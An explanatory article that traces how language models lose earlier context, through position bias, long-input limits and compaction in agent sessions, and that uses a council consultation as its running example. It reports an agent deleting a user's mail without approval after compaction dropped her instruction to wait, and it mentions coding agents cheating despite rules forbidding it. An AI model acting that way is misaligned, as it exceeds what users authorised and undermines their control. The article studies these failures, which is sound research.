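# Why language models lose earlier context and drop minority views: context access, retrieval or representation

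## What do the two failures look like, and what are the possible causes?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. People use these models to summarise documents, answer questions and run agents, which are programs in which the model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files or sending email, over a session that may last hours. In this work, a model sometimes answers as if an earlier part of its input did not exist. It also sometimes gives the common opinion or the typical answer and leaves out a rarer one that belonged there. The possible causes of these two errors overlap, and an omission can look the same whichever cause produced it.

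Suppose a town council wants to build flats on a riverside car park and receives 200 comments from residents. Most are about lost parking, traffic and the height of the building, and a fair number welcome the housing. Twelve people object because the plan would close the only step-free path from the bus station to the health centre, which crosses the car park. An officer gives all 200 comments to a model and asks for every distinct ground of objection, with the number of people behind each. The summary is fluent and well ordered but doesn't mention the path, and someone who hadn't read the comments would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. This is an error rather than an editorial choice, because the officer asked for every ground.

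The objection about the path is a minority view, an opinion that only a small share of a group holds. Leaving it out also flattens the residents, or portrays them as more uniform than they are.

English councils already work in roughly this way. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry, describes PlanAI, a tool that the University of Liverpool developed with the planning service for Greater Cambridge. In a trial, it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. The Royal Borough of Greenwich, which tested the tool later, had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), some thematic reports did not at first show how many responses each issue had drawn, so an objection from twelve people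 could look the same as one from eighty. There is also a realistic risk that summaries leave out some views entirely. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models and found that their summaries of public opinion systematically under-represented minority viewpoints.

Loss of earlier context is easiest to see in long sessions. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting mail. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the session and lost the instruction.

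In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. Their agent reviewed a mailbox under the same instruction in 100 sessions, and deleted nothing while it still had the full history. After a summary replaced the history and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it.

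### How a model processes text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. If the council's 200 comments average 90 words each, they total 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens. At the same average length, Greenwich's 3,000 comments would total about 360,000 tokens.

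The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for its current models and 200,000 for its older ones. The council's file fits easily in either, but a file the size of Greenwich's fits only in the larger. Instructions, documents, search results and the model's own reply all count towards the limit. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills, well before it is full.

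When a session outgrows the window, some chat software discards the oldest messages first. Agents more often rely on compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter summary. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the software usually asks the model to summarise its work so far at around 90–95% of the window, then discards the original text and restarts from the summary. The agent can still reopen files that the summary omits, but it cannot recover an omitted instruction that existed only in the conversation.

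Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and match human preferences. In one common method, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes, people rank sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. The knowledge that training stores in the weights is called parametric knowledge. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so anything specific to this council's consultation has to be in the input.

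A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers revise. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the initial list as a context-free definition that later layers refine. For example, "bank" starts out ambiguous and comes to mean a riverbank if "mud" and "fish" appear nearby.

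Attention does much of this refining. It is the operation by which each token weighs the tokens before it and takes information from them. Every layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and in the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, a head computes for token *i* the sum

Σ a(*i*, *j*) · x(*j*) · W, over all positions *j* up to and including *i*.

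Here x(*j*) is the hidden state at position *j*, W is a block of the model's weights that determines what information the head copies, and a(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the thousands of tokens in the council's file split a fixed total of attention in each head. A token can draw only on what precedes it, so a question placed after the comments doesn't affect how the model encodes them.

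After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### One comment, five steps

Comment 117, from one of the twelve objectors, reaches the summary only if five steps succeed, and any of them can fail. Someone must supply the comment to the model, and the model must encode it, find it when writing the summary, use it correctly and express it.

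An access failure occurs when the needed text is not in the input when the model answers, because software cut it or left it out of a summary, or because nobody supplied it. For example, MHCLG reports that about 5% of respondents to Greater Cambridge's latest consultation opted out of AI summarising, and officers analysed their responses by hand. If an office forgot to merge the two sets of responses, the final report would omit those people's views. PlanAI also assigns comments to policies, and the Greenwich team found some of the tags inaccurate. If comment 117 is tagged only for parking, the model may not receive it when summarising comments on access to health services.

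Next, the model has to **encode** what the comment is about in its hidden states: a step-free path, a health centre, an objection. A representation failure occurs when this information is missing or blurred in the model's internal states or weights. Beckmann and Queloz suggest how blurring might happen. A model learns only the distinctions that help it predict text, and it fits more features into a layer than the layer has neurons by letting them overlap, which causes some interference between them. The model could in principle represent comment 117 as another complaint about the car park. The mechanism alone doesn't show whether this happens often enough to explain missing objections, so that would have to be tested.

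**Found.** When the model writes the summary, attention has to bring information from comment 117 to the point of writing. A retrieval failure occurs when the text is in the input, or the fact is in the weights, but the model does not bring it up when needed. Distractors (irrelevant text in the input) can cause this failure. So can position bias, a change in how well a model uses a piece of text that depends only on the text's position. The best-known form is "lost in the middle", in which the model uses text at the start and end of an input better than text in between. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), one model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell from 96% with the task at the end to 8% with it in the middle.

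A model can encode information well and still give a wrong answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports an experiment with probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information out of hidden states. The probes could be used to locate the crucial information in the input, but the models often failed to use that information in their answers. This suggests that the models had not lost track of the location. It remains unclear whether they failed to retrieve the content or retrieved it but then made a mistake.

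A use failure occurs when the model finds the right text, and can even recite it, but still answers wrongly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, a model correctly calculated that x3 is 146. When 25,000 blank spaces were inserted before the question, the model restated all the conditions correctly and worked out that x2 is 100, but then answered that the value of x2 was missing. In the council's case, the model might copy out comment 117 accurately and then count it as a complaint about parking.

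A **voicing failure** occurs when the model encodes a view or fact but almost never puts it in its output. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents an extreme case with factual questions, where a model's internal scores can identify the correct answer perfectly although the model practically never generates it, even over a large number of attempts. Similarly, a model may encode an objection from twelve people but repeatedly leave it out of a consultation summary, because such summaries usually have room for only four or five themes.

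The steps are in logical order, but the model does not run them one after another. Encoding and finding both happen in every layer, and attention contributes to each. For a particular error, a researcher can still ask which of the five conditions held.

### Words that change meaning between papers

"Representation" can mean the hidden states that a model computes from its input, or what training has stored in the weights. Ferrando and colleagues use the word in the first sense, interchangeably with "activations". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoding" for storage in the weights. The weights determine which hidden states an input produces, and Beckmann and Queloz accordingly describe features as residing in the weights and appearing in the activations. A model whose training never taught it to distinguish step-free access from access in general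 will probably fail to distinguish them in comment 117 too.

The distinction matters most when the model has no file to read. If the officer supplies no comments and asks what residents are likely to object to, the model has to answer from its weights. A representation failure then means training left no usable trace of the objection, while in a retrieval failure the trace exists but the question does not lead the model to use it.

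Researchers also measure encoding in different ways, so a fact could pass one test and fail another. Calderon and colleagues show a model the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. They count the fact as encoded if the model supplies the answer in more than half of the gradable attempts, either by completing the passage or by replying to a direct question placed after it. They count it as known only if the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded and when it is reversed. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. *Inside-Out* tests whether some score computed from the model's internals ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on its outward behaviour.

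"Retrieval" is even more ambiguous. Du and colleagues use it to mean attending to a passage in the input and reciting it. Others use it to mean bringing up a fact from the weights, which Calderon and colleagues call "recall". In "retrieval-augmented generation", it refers to an external search system that selects documents and places them in the context window before the model answers. If that system misses comment 117, the model never receives the comment, so by the definitions above this is an access failure, not a retrieval failure.

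### Why the cause matters

A fix for one cause may not work for another. Wang and colleagues restated the lost instruction in the first message after compaction, and sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. The drop fits an access failure, but the remaining 13 sessions don't, because the agent deleted mail even with the instruction back in its input.

Calderon and colleagues similarly distinguish between facts missing from a model's weights and facts the model has stored but cannot recall. Adding missing facts requires changes to pretraining, such as a larger model or broader data, while improving recall requires changes to post-training. Confusing the two problems could mean paying for a larger model when the smaller one had already stored the fact.

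| Failure | A repair that fits | A repair that misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Put the text back into the input; keep standing instructions outside the summary | Telling the model to read more carefully |
| Representation | Train the model on the missing fact or distinction; for a fact, state it in the input | A reminder to look harder for it |
| Retrieval | Shorten the input, move the text, or name the subject in the question | A larger context window |
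| Use | Have the model copy out the relevant text and answer from the copy | A better search system |
| Voicing | Ask explicitly for rarer views; change post-training | More background documents |

The officer can tell little from the faulty summary about which row applies. She could ask the model whether anyone objected to the loss of a step-free path, and a correct reply would show that the comments were in the input and that the model had encoded them. But the question contains the words that make comment 117 easy to find, so the omission from the summary could still have been a failure of retrieval, use or voicing.

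## How much do current models still lose early or middle text?

Comment 117 of 200 sits a little past the middle of the council's file, which in 2023 was close to the worst place for it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different positions in the set. The content stayed the same, so any consistent change in accuracy had to come from position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, higher when the document was near the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, could lose more than 20 percentage points when the answer moved to the middle.

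The position of relevant text affects newer models much less than older ones, usually lowering their scores by a few points. The loss from length alone depends heavily on the task.

### The same experiment in 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models, which ranged from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion weights) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each question came with 20 documents. One held the answer, and the other 19 were random picks from the same dataset. The answer document stood first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The team ran 500 questions at each position in each of four languages and scored replies by exact match with the reference answer.

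The table gives each model's spread, which is its accuracy at the best position minus its accuracy at the worst, in percentage points. All eight models answered without a long reasoning phase.

| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
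| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

In English, six of the eight models have a spread below 3 points, compared with 20 points for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the gap is too wide for the questions alone to explain.

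Some of the remaining difference between positions may be chance. A spread of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five positions will usually beat the worst by a few questions just by luck. For GPT-5.2, it's unclear from the figures whether there is a slight position bias or none. The shape of the curves is better evidence of a real effect, because most of the models were still more accurate at the two ends than in the middle, and chance would be unlikely to produce the same shape so often.

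Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected. The smallest model is more affected than the rest, but the trend is weak above 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times the size of Qwen3-8B and has the same average spread. Language also matters. Three of the largest models have spreads of 5.5 points or more in Arabic.

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often called thinking models, did better still. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 varied less with position. The team examined 65 questions on which the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the ordinary one. In 25, the ordinary version failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 18, it cited documents but left out the most relevant one, and in the remaining 22 the cause was unclear. So extra reasoning helped the model partly with finding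 the right document and partly with judging between documents it had already found.

Two things limit how useful the experiment's results are to a council. The number of documents never changed, so the experiment measures the effect of position but not of length. The documents were also random, which makes them easy to dismiss, whereas 200 comments about one car park resemble each other closely. Much larger effects still occur in other set-ups. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, for example, moved the task itself rather than one document among twenty.

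### What happens as the window fills

Studies after 2023 disagreed about whether the U-shape was general. Liu and colleagues had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a later benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens found no such curve. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the number of tokens was the wrong measure. They used relative length instead:

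relative length = length of the input ÷ size of the model's context window

An input of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token one.

Their test used four sets of 100 short puzzles. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. A lookup question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states outright. A reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer. The team placed the puzzle at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the length of that text so that it filled from 6% to 100% of the model's context window. They tested six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

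They measured the depth of the U as

(accuracy at start − accuracy in middle) + (accuracy at end − accuracy in middle),

and set it to zero unless both differences were positive. Averaged over the models, the U was deepest when the input filled about 38% of the window for lookup questions and about 25% for reasoning questions. Beyond half of the window it shrank sharply. The middle had not recovered. Accuracy at the start had dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. In a nearly full window, the models therefore did best with the latest text, and an instruction at the start of a long session was in one of the worst places.

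Position mostly affected whether a model found the text, so this bias is largely a retrieval failure. When a model answered the lookup question correctly, its accuracy on the paired reasoning question varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all.

The council's 24,000 tokens would fill 12% of a 200,000-token window and 2.4% of a million-token one. Greenwich's 360,000 tokens would fill 36% of the million-token window. If the pattern carries over to current models, both files fall in the range where models do worst on text in the middle. However, Veseli and colleagues tested no window above 128,000 tokens, and all six of their models are now old. They also suspect that the U-shape comes from training on mostly short texts, so different training could change it.

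### Rules in a coding agent's file

In both of these experiments, a question points the model back to a passage, but nothing later in a conversation points back to a standing rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tests such a rule in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a file of project rules at the start of each session. McMillan put one rule into a 250-line file, requiring the agent to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 50 sessions with the rule at each of lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250. Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 524 functions.

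Compliance at the five positions, from top to bottom, was 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8%. A test for any effect of position gave a p-value of 0.83, and a test for a U-shape gave 0.94. Differences at least this large would be common if position had no effect.

This result doesn't prove that position makes no difference, because the study could rule out only effects above about 6 percentage points. It would have missed the spreads of 2 to 3 points that Li and colleagues found in English. The file was also short and came at the start of the session, so once the agent had read code and written some of its own, lines 2 and 250 were both early text.

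McMillan's data weakly suggest some loss over that longer distance. The odds that the agent would follow the rule were about 5.6% lower with each additional function it wrote in a session. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and it varied considerably between tasks. Compliance fell steeply while the agent built an analytics page but showed no steady decline while it added a login system. The agent may have followed the rule less because more text had accumulated after it, but the kinds of function also changed as sessions went on, and this design can't separate the two effects.

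The same study varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines and detected no effect. The evidence for a true null is firmer here, because a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by roughly ten to one. But even 500 lines is a tiny input by current standards.

### Length apart from position

To measure the effect of length alone, a test has to add text without giving the model more to work out. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) comes close to this with a benchmark that extends the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. The model receives entries for scientific papers, each with a list of references, and has to decide whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. In some questions it must instead pick the connected paper from several candidates, or count all the papers reachable from a starting point. The rest of the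 input is unrelated material, such as Linux source code, essays or Wikipedia passages. The benchmark shuffles the entries in with this filler, so no position is favoured.

The team lengthened the filler from 200,000 to 500,000 and then 922,000 tokens for two models. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% throughout, while Gemini-3.8-Flash went from 71% to 64% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 examples at each length, the Gemini figures are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of more than 20 points. Neither model's score collapsed when the input more than quadrupled.

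Question difficulty mattered much more. With the input held at 200,000 tokens, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 83% to 87% on chains of up to 16 papers and 59% on chains of 32. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model related to Luna, fell from 75% at 8 papers to 54% at 32.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found a far steeper loss with length. Roig generated sets of documents from a database, so that every question had a known answer, and ran 172 billion tokens through 35 open-weight models. Some questions required finding a fact in a single document, some required counting, adding up or comparing facts across documents, and some were about things the documents did not contain. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 26 models that could take both lengths lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. The eleven models that were also tested at 200,000 tokens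 lost an average of 23.9 points from the shortest length.

Individual models differed widely from those averages. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B fell from 94% to 83% between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 fell from 93% to 38% over the same range, and at 200,000 tokens it made up answers to 72% of the questions about things that were not in the text. Both models officially accept inputs of that length.

Roig made the inputs longer by adding documents, so questions that count across documents also had more to count. The single-document questions better isolate the effect of length, because the added documents didn't help answer them. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score on those questions fell about 11 points, from 93% to 82%. Its score on the cross-document questions, which also required more work as the inputs grew, fell 32 points, from 93% to 61%.

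Roig's results conflict with GraphNIAH less than they appear to, because Roig's models are older, several were near the limit of their context windows, and the added documents resembled the relevant ones. A consultation is closer to Roig's case, because comment 117 is surrounded by other comments. In both studies, a drop in performance could also mean that the model found the text but misused it, since Du and colleagues found that longer inputs reduced performance even when models recited the relevant text perfectly.

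Anthropic has published results at still greater lengths on GraphWalks, a test in which the input describes a network of nodes and the links between them. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the nodes are named with hexadecimal hashes, which are strings of random-looking digits and letters. In one version, Parents, the model must find the nodes that link directly to a given node. In the other, BFS (breadth-first search), it must start from one node and work outwards through the network step by step. The F1 score falls when the model leaves out correct nodes or adds wrong ones.

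| Model | BFS, 256K tokens | BFS, 1M tokens | Parents, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

The Mythos 5 scores come from Agentpedia, a website that took them from Anthropic's system card, the document of test results published with a model. The comparison of the two Opus models comes from jc-aiwiki's *claude opus 4 8*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only a different test, ProgramBench, under long context, so it adds no comparable scores.

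When inputs grew from 256,000 to one million tokens, Mythos 5's score on BFS fell by about 12 points and Opus 4.8's by about 18. The longer inputs probably hold larger networks, in which case some of that loss comes from extra searching rather than length. Opus's BFS score at one million tokens rose from 40.3 to 68.1 from one version to the next, so a figure for "long-context performance" goes out of date within months.

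### Why finding one passage is nearly solved and combining many is not

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents and 79.4 on BFS, both with million-token inputs. In Parents, every relevant link contains the hash given in the question, so the model can match strings. In BFS, the question gives only the starting node, so the model has to find that node's neighbours before it knows which hashes to look for next. If it misses one link, it may not find any of the nodes beyond it.

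Parents is close to a recall test, in which the model has to find something the input states outright and usually gets words to search by. In an aggregation test, the model has to work out something that no single passage contains, such as a total or the result of a long series of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds directly. At 512,000 tokens, the strongest commercial models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored roughly the maximum on recall. The best open-weight models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens.

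The same models did badly on other tasks. In one, the input describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls hidden under them, and then lists a long series of swaps. The model has to give the final positions of the balls on one table, which means finding the swaps at that table, about one in a hundred, and applying them all in order. A person with pen and paper can usually do this perfectly. The commercial models often did no better than random guessing on this task, and no better than similarly crude strategies on two others, which involved piles of coins and a stock-market order book.

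Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve these tasks, although an agent in ordinary use might well do so. Some open-weight thinking models also tried to write out every swap and ran out of the space allowed for their reasoning. Their low scores therefore partly reflect how they worked rather than lost text. However, doubling the space from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little or no further gain.

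Arithmetic explains part of the gap between recall and aggregation. Suppose a model detects each relevant comment with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of detecting at least one of *k* comments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of detecting all of them is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.8 and the council's twelve objectors, the model is almost certain to detect at least one objection about the step-free path, but it has only a 7% chance of detecting all twelve. Even at *p* = 0.99, that chance is just 89%.

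On these assumptions, the officer has more reason to doubt the numbers in the summary than the list of grounds. But assuming independence is generous, because the twelve objectors describe the same path in similar words, and whatever leads a model to miss one of them may lead it to miss the rest.

Such errors mount up quickly on GraphNIAH's counting questions. Four of the eight models got none right. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 79% correctly when the group of connected papers had 100 members and 25% when it had 250. If its chance of catching each paper had stayed the same, it would have scored about 55% on the larger group, so it became less reliable per paper as the group grew. Each score probably rests on only about thirty questions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

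Tran and Saparov think that models often stop searching too soon. As evidence, they took multiple-choice questions that always had a correct answer and added a fifth option saying that none of the papers was reachable. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote about half as much before answering. All the facts it needed were still in the input, but the new option let it answer without finding a reachable paper. Gemini-3.8-Flash stayed at 97%, so its counting errors may have a different source, such as losing track of which papers it had already counted.

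## Was the missing text still in the input?

In GraphNIAH and LEAPS, the whole text was in the input when the model answered. Everyday software often removes some of the text before sending the rest to the model. If comment 117 was not in the final input, neither its position nor the model's reasoning can explain its absence from the summary. An access failure is the easiest of the five failures to confirm, because anyone with the exact input can search it for the comment.

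### How text leaves the input

Truncation deletes part of an input and leaves the rest unchanged. A sliding window, for example, keeps only the most recent messages. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes several products that truncate. OpenAI's Assistants API can keep the last few messages, or drop messages from the middle until the rest fit. OpenCode, a coding agent, can clear the results of old actions, such as the contents of a file it read earlier.

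Compaction, which puts a summary in place of the old text, works roughly as follows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in most of its rivals:

1. The agent sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the user's message.
2. The model replies, often with a request for an action such as opening a file. The agent carries out the action, adds the reply and the result to the history, and calls the model again. One message from the user can set off dozens of these rounds.
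3. Before each call, the software compares the length of the history with a threshold somewhat below the size of the context window.
4. When the history passes the threshold, the software sends all of it to the model and asks for a summary.
5. The session continues from the summary, so the next compaction works on a text that already contains it.

The full history usually stays on disk, but later calls to the model do not include it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate how much money and time it would take to return to it for every question. At Claude Fable 5 prices, writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

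### The summary comes before the question

At step 4, the model has to choose what to keep without knowing what the user will ask later. Suppose the officer works through the riverside file with an agent all morning, and the agent compacts its history at noon. If her questions so far have been about parking, a summary that leaves out the path looks complete. But when she asks about access to the health centre at two o'clock, the summary is inadequate because it omits the path.

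Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game. A "condenser" reads the history and writes a message of at most B bits. An "interpreter" then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists have long studied the same set-up as one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message without knowing the question. Any condenser and interpreter can serve as strategies for Alice and Bob, and vice versa, with the same errors. The shortest summary needed to answer a set of questions at a given error rate is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message Alice could send, so known limits on her message also apply to compaction.

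Those limits come from counting. A message of B bits can take only 2^B forms. If two different histories lead to the same message, the interpreter has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them whenever the question turns on the difference. Say the officer might ask whether any particular resident, in a town of 50,000, was among the 200 who commented. The message needs a separate form for every possible group of 200 people, which gives

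B ≥ log₂(number of possible groups) ≥ 200 × log₂(50,000 ÷ 200) ≈ 1,600 bits.

No model could answer every such question correctly from fewer than 1,600 bits. That is only about 200 characters of text, so this theoretical limit would rarely constrain a real agent. Actual summaries lose far more information than the limit requires.

Tirmazi and colleagues measured this with Anthropic's compaction service and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it that they would later ask only whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model got 51% to 56% of the answers wrong over three runs, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in its input, it got 2% wrong. The summaries described what kinds of address were on the list, such as fake bank pages and sites about Canadian hockey, but recorded very few of the addresses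 themselves.

The summaries were also very short, with less than one bit per address. Even an ideal encoding of that length would have got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so part of the loss came from the summaries' length and the rest from the choice of what to include. A list of arbitrary addresses is unusually hard to summarise, because the addresses have far less in common than 200 comments about one car park. But the twelve objections are also particular items, and a description of the general character of the comments would omit them.

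### Deleted evidence that looks like a length effect

Researchers also truncate inputs to test whether a model does better with less text. A common method keeps the beginning and end of the input and deletes the middle. If someone kept 75% of the council's file this way, and the comments were all the same length, comments 1 to 75 and 126 to 200 would remain, and comment 117 would be gone. A summary that omitted the path would then count as evidence that shortening the input hurts the model, although the model never received the objection.

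In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) separated the two effects by shortening the same samples in two ways. One was the usual cut from the middle. The other identified the text needed for the answer and deleted only distractors. The main benchmark, BABILong, scatters short statements about who went where and picked up what through passages from old books, then asks a question about the statements. Each model answered 240 questions at each length. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 and how they changed when a quarter of the input remained.

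| Model | Score with full input | Change after cutting the middle | Change after cutting distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | −0.138 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | −0.613 | +0.017 |

After text was cut from the middle, fewer than 1% of the samples still contained all the relevant statements. The best model's accuracy dropped the most, as expected if deletion caused the drop, because it had the most correct answers to lose. On the simplest questions, with inputs of 32,000 tokens, Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 95% to 30% after this cut. It fell from 100% to 95%, a difference of one question out of twenty, when only distractors were removed.

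The results on GraphWalks were similar. Cutting the middle lowered all four models' scores by 0.35 to 0.43, while cutting distractors made no significant difference. The only clear sign that a shorter input helped is therefore the two smaller models' gains on BABILong. These gains are modest, and Haiku still scored only 0.279. The average may understate the benefit because a quarter of the BABILong samples contained no book passages and so had no distractors to cut.

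Arjmandi could tell distractors from evidence because the benchmarks come with answers. Ordinary software doesn't have those answers, and even with them the two are hard to tell apart. In another test, the model had to reproduce one earlier reply from a long conversation. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.112 after other messages were removed, even though that reply was still in the input. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding messages had been useful too.

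A model can also describe the remaining text accurately. One benchmark asked for the most or least common label in a list, where every item counts. Arjmandi marked the answers against the shortened list, and no score changed significantly. A model that receives a quarter of the council's comments might describe that quarter correctly, and readers couldn't tell from the summary that the rest were missing.

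### What compaction leaves out

Truncation removes text regardless of its content, whereas in compaction a model chooses what to keep. Salle and colleagues examined what was kept in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code in which compaction had occurred. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction and to check whether each one survived in the next summary. Overall, 19% did not. With a second model from a different developer, the figure was 24.5%.

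The losses were very uneven. Feature requirements, which describe what to build, disappeared 6% of the time. Process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, disappeared 36% of the time, and scope exclusions, which list what the agent should leave alone, disappeared 37% of the time. The sample is small (only about six feature requirements disappeared), but a sixfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

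Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. Prohibitions are also the instructions that an agent cannot recover by reopening its files.

Asking for such instructions in the summary does not reliably preserve them. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. The summary prompt called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but on average the first summary still left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Part of that increase arose because the GPT models, which omitted more rules than Claude Opus 4.6, also compacted more often and so produced more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 rules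 per summary, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6.

Task scores barely reflected any of this. For the two models with the largest windows that compacted regularly, scores were about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The missing rules also did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested repeated compaction on an 88-turn conversation they had written. It included 20 project decisions that each departed from normal practice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Claude kept 91% of the decisions after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. With the full conversation in the input, it kept all of them.

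When a decision was missing, the model went back to the usual practice and gave no sign of doubt. But when Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary and asked about 20 of them, the model answered 40% correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 60%. The share that survives is uncertain, because in a further test the same model got nothing right after much milder compression. A missing preference is less obvious than a missing measurement because the model can answer the question from general knowledge. An access failure can therefore lead the model to give the typical answer, even when it would have followed a rarer one had that still been in the input.

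### Harm that missing text does not explain

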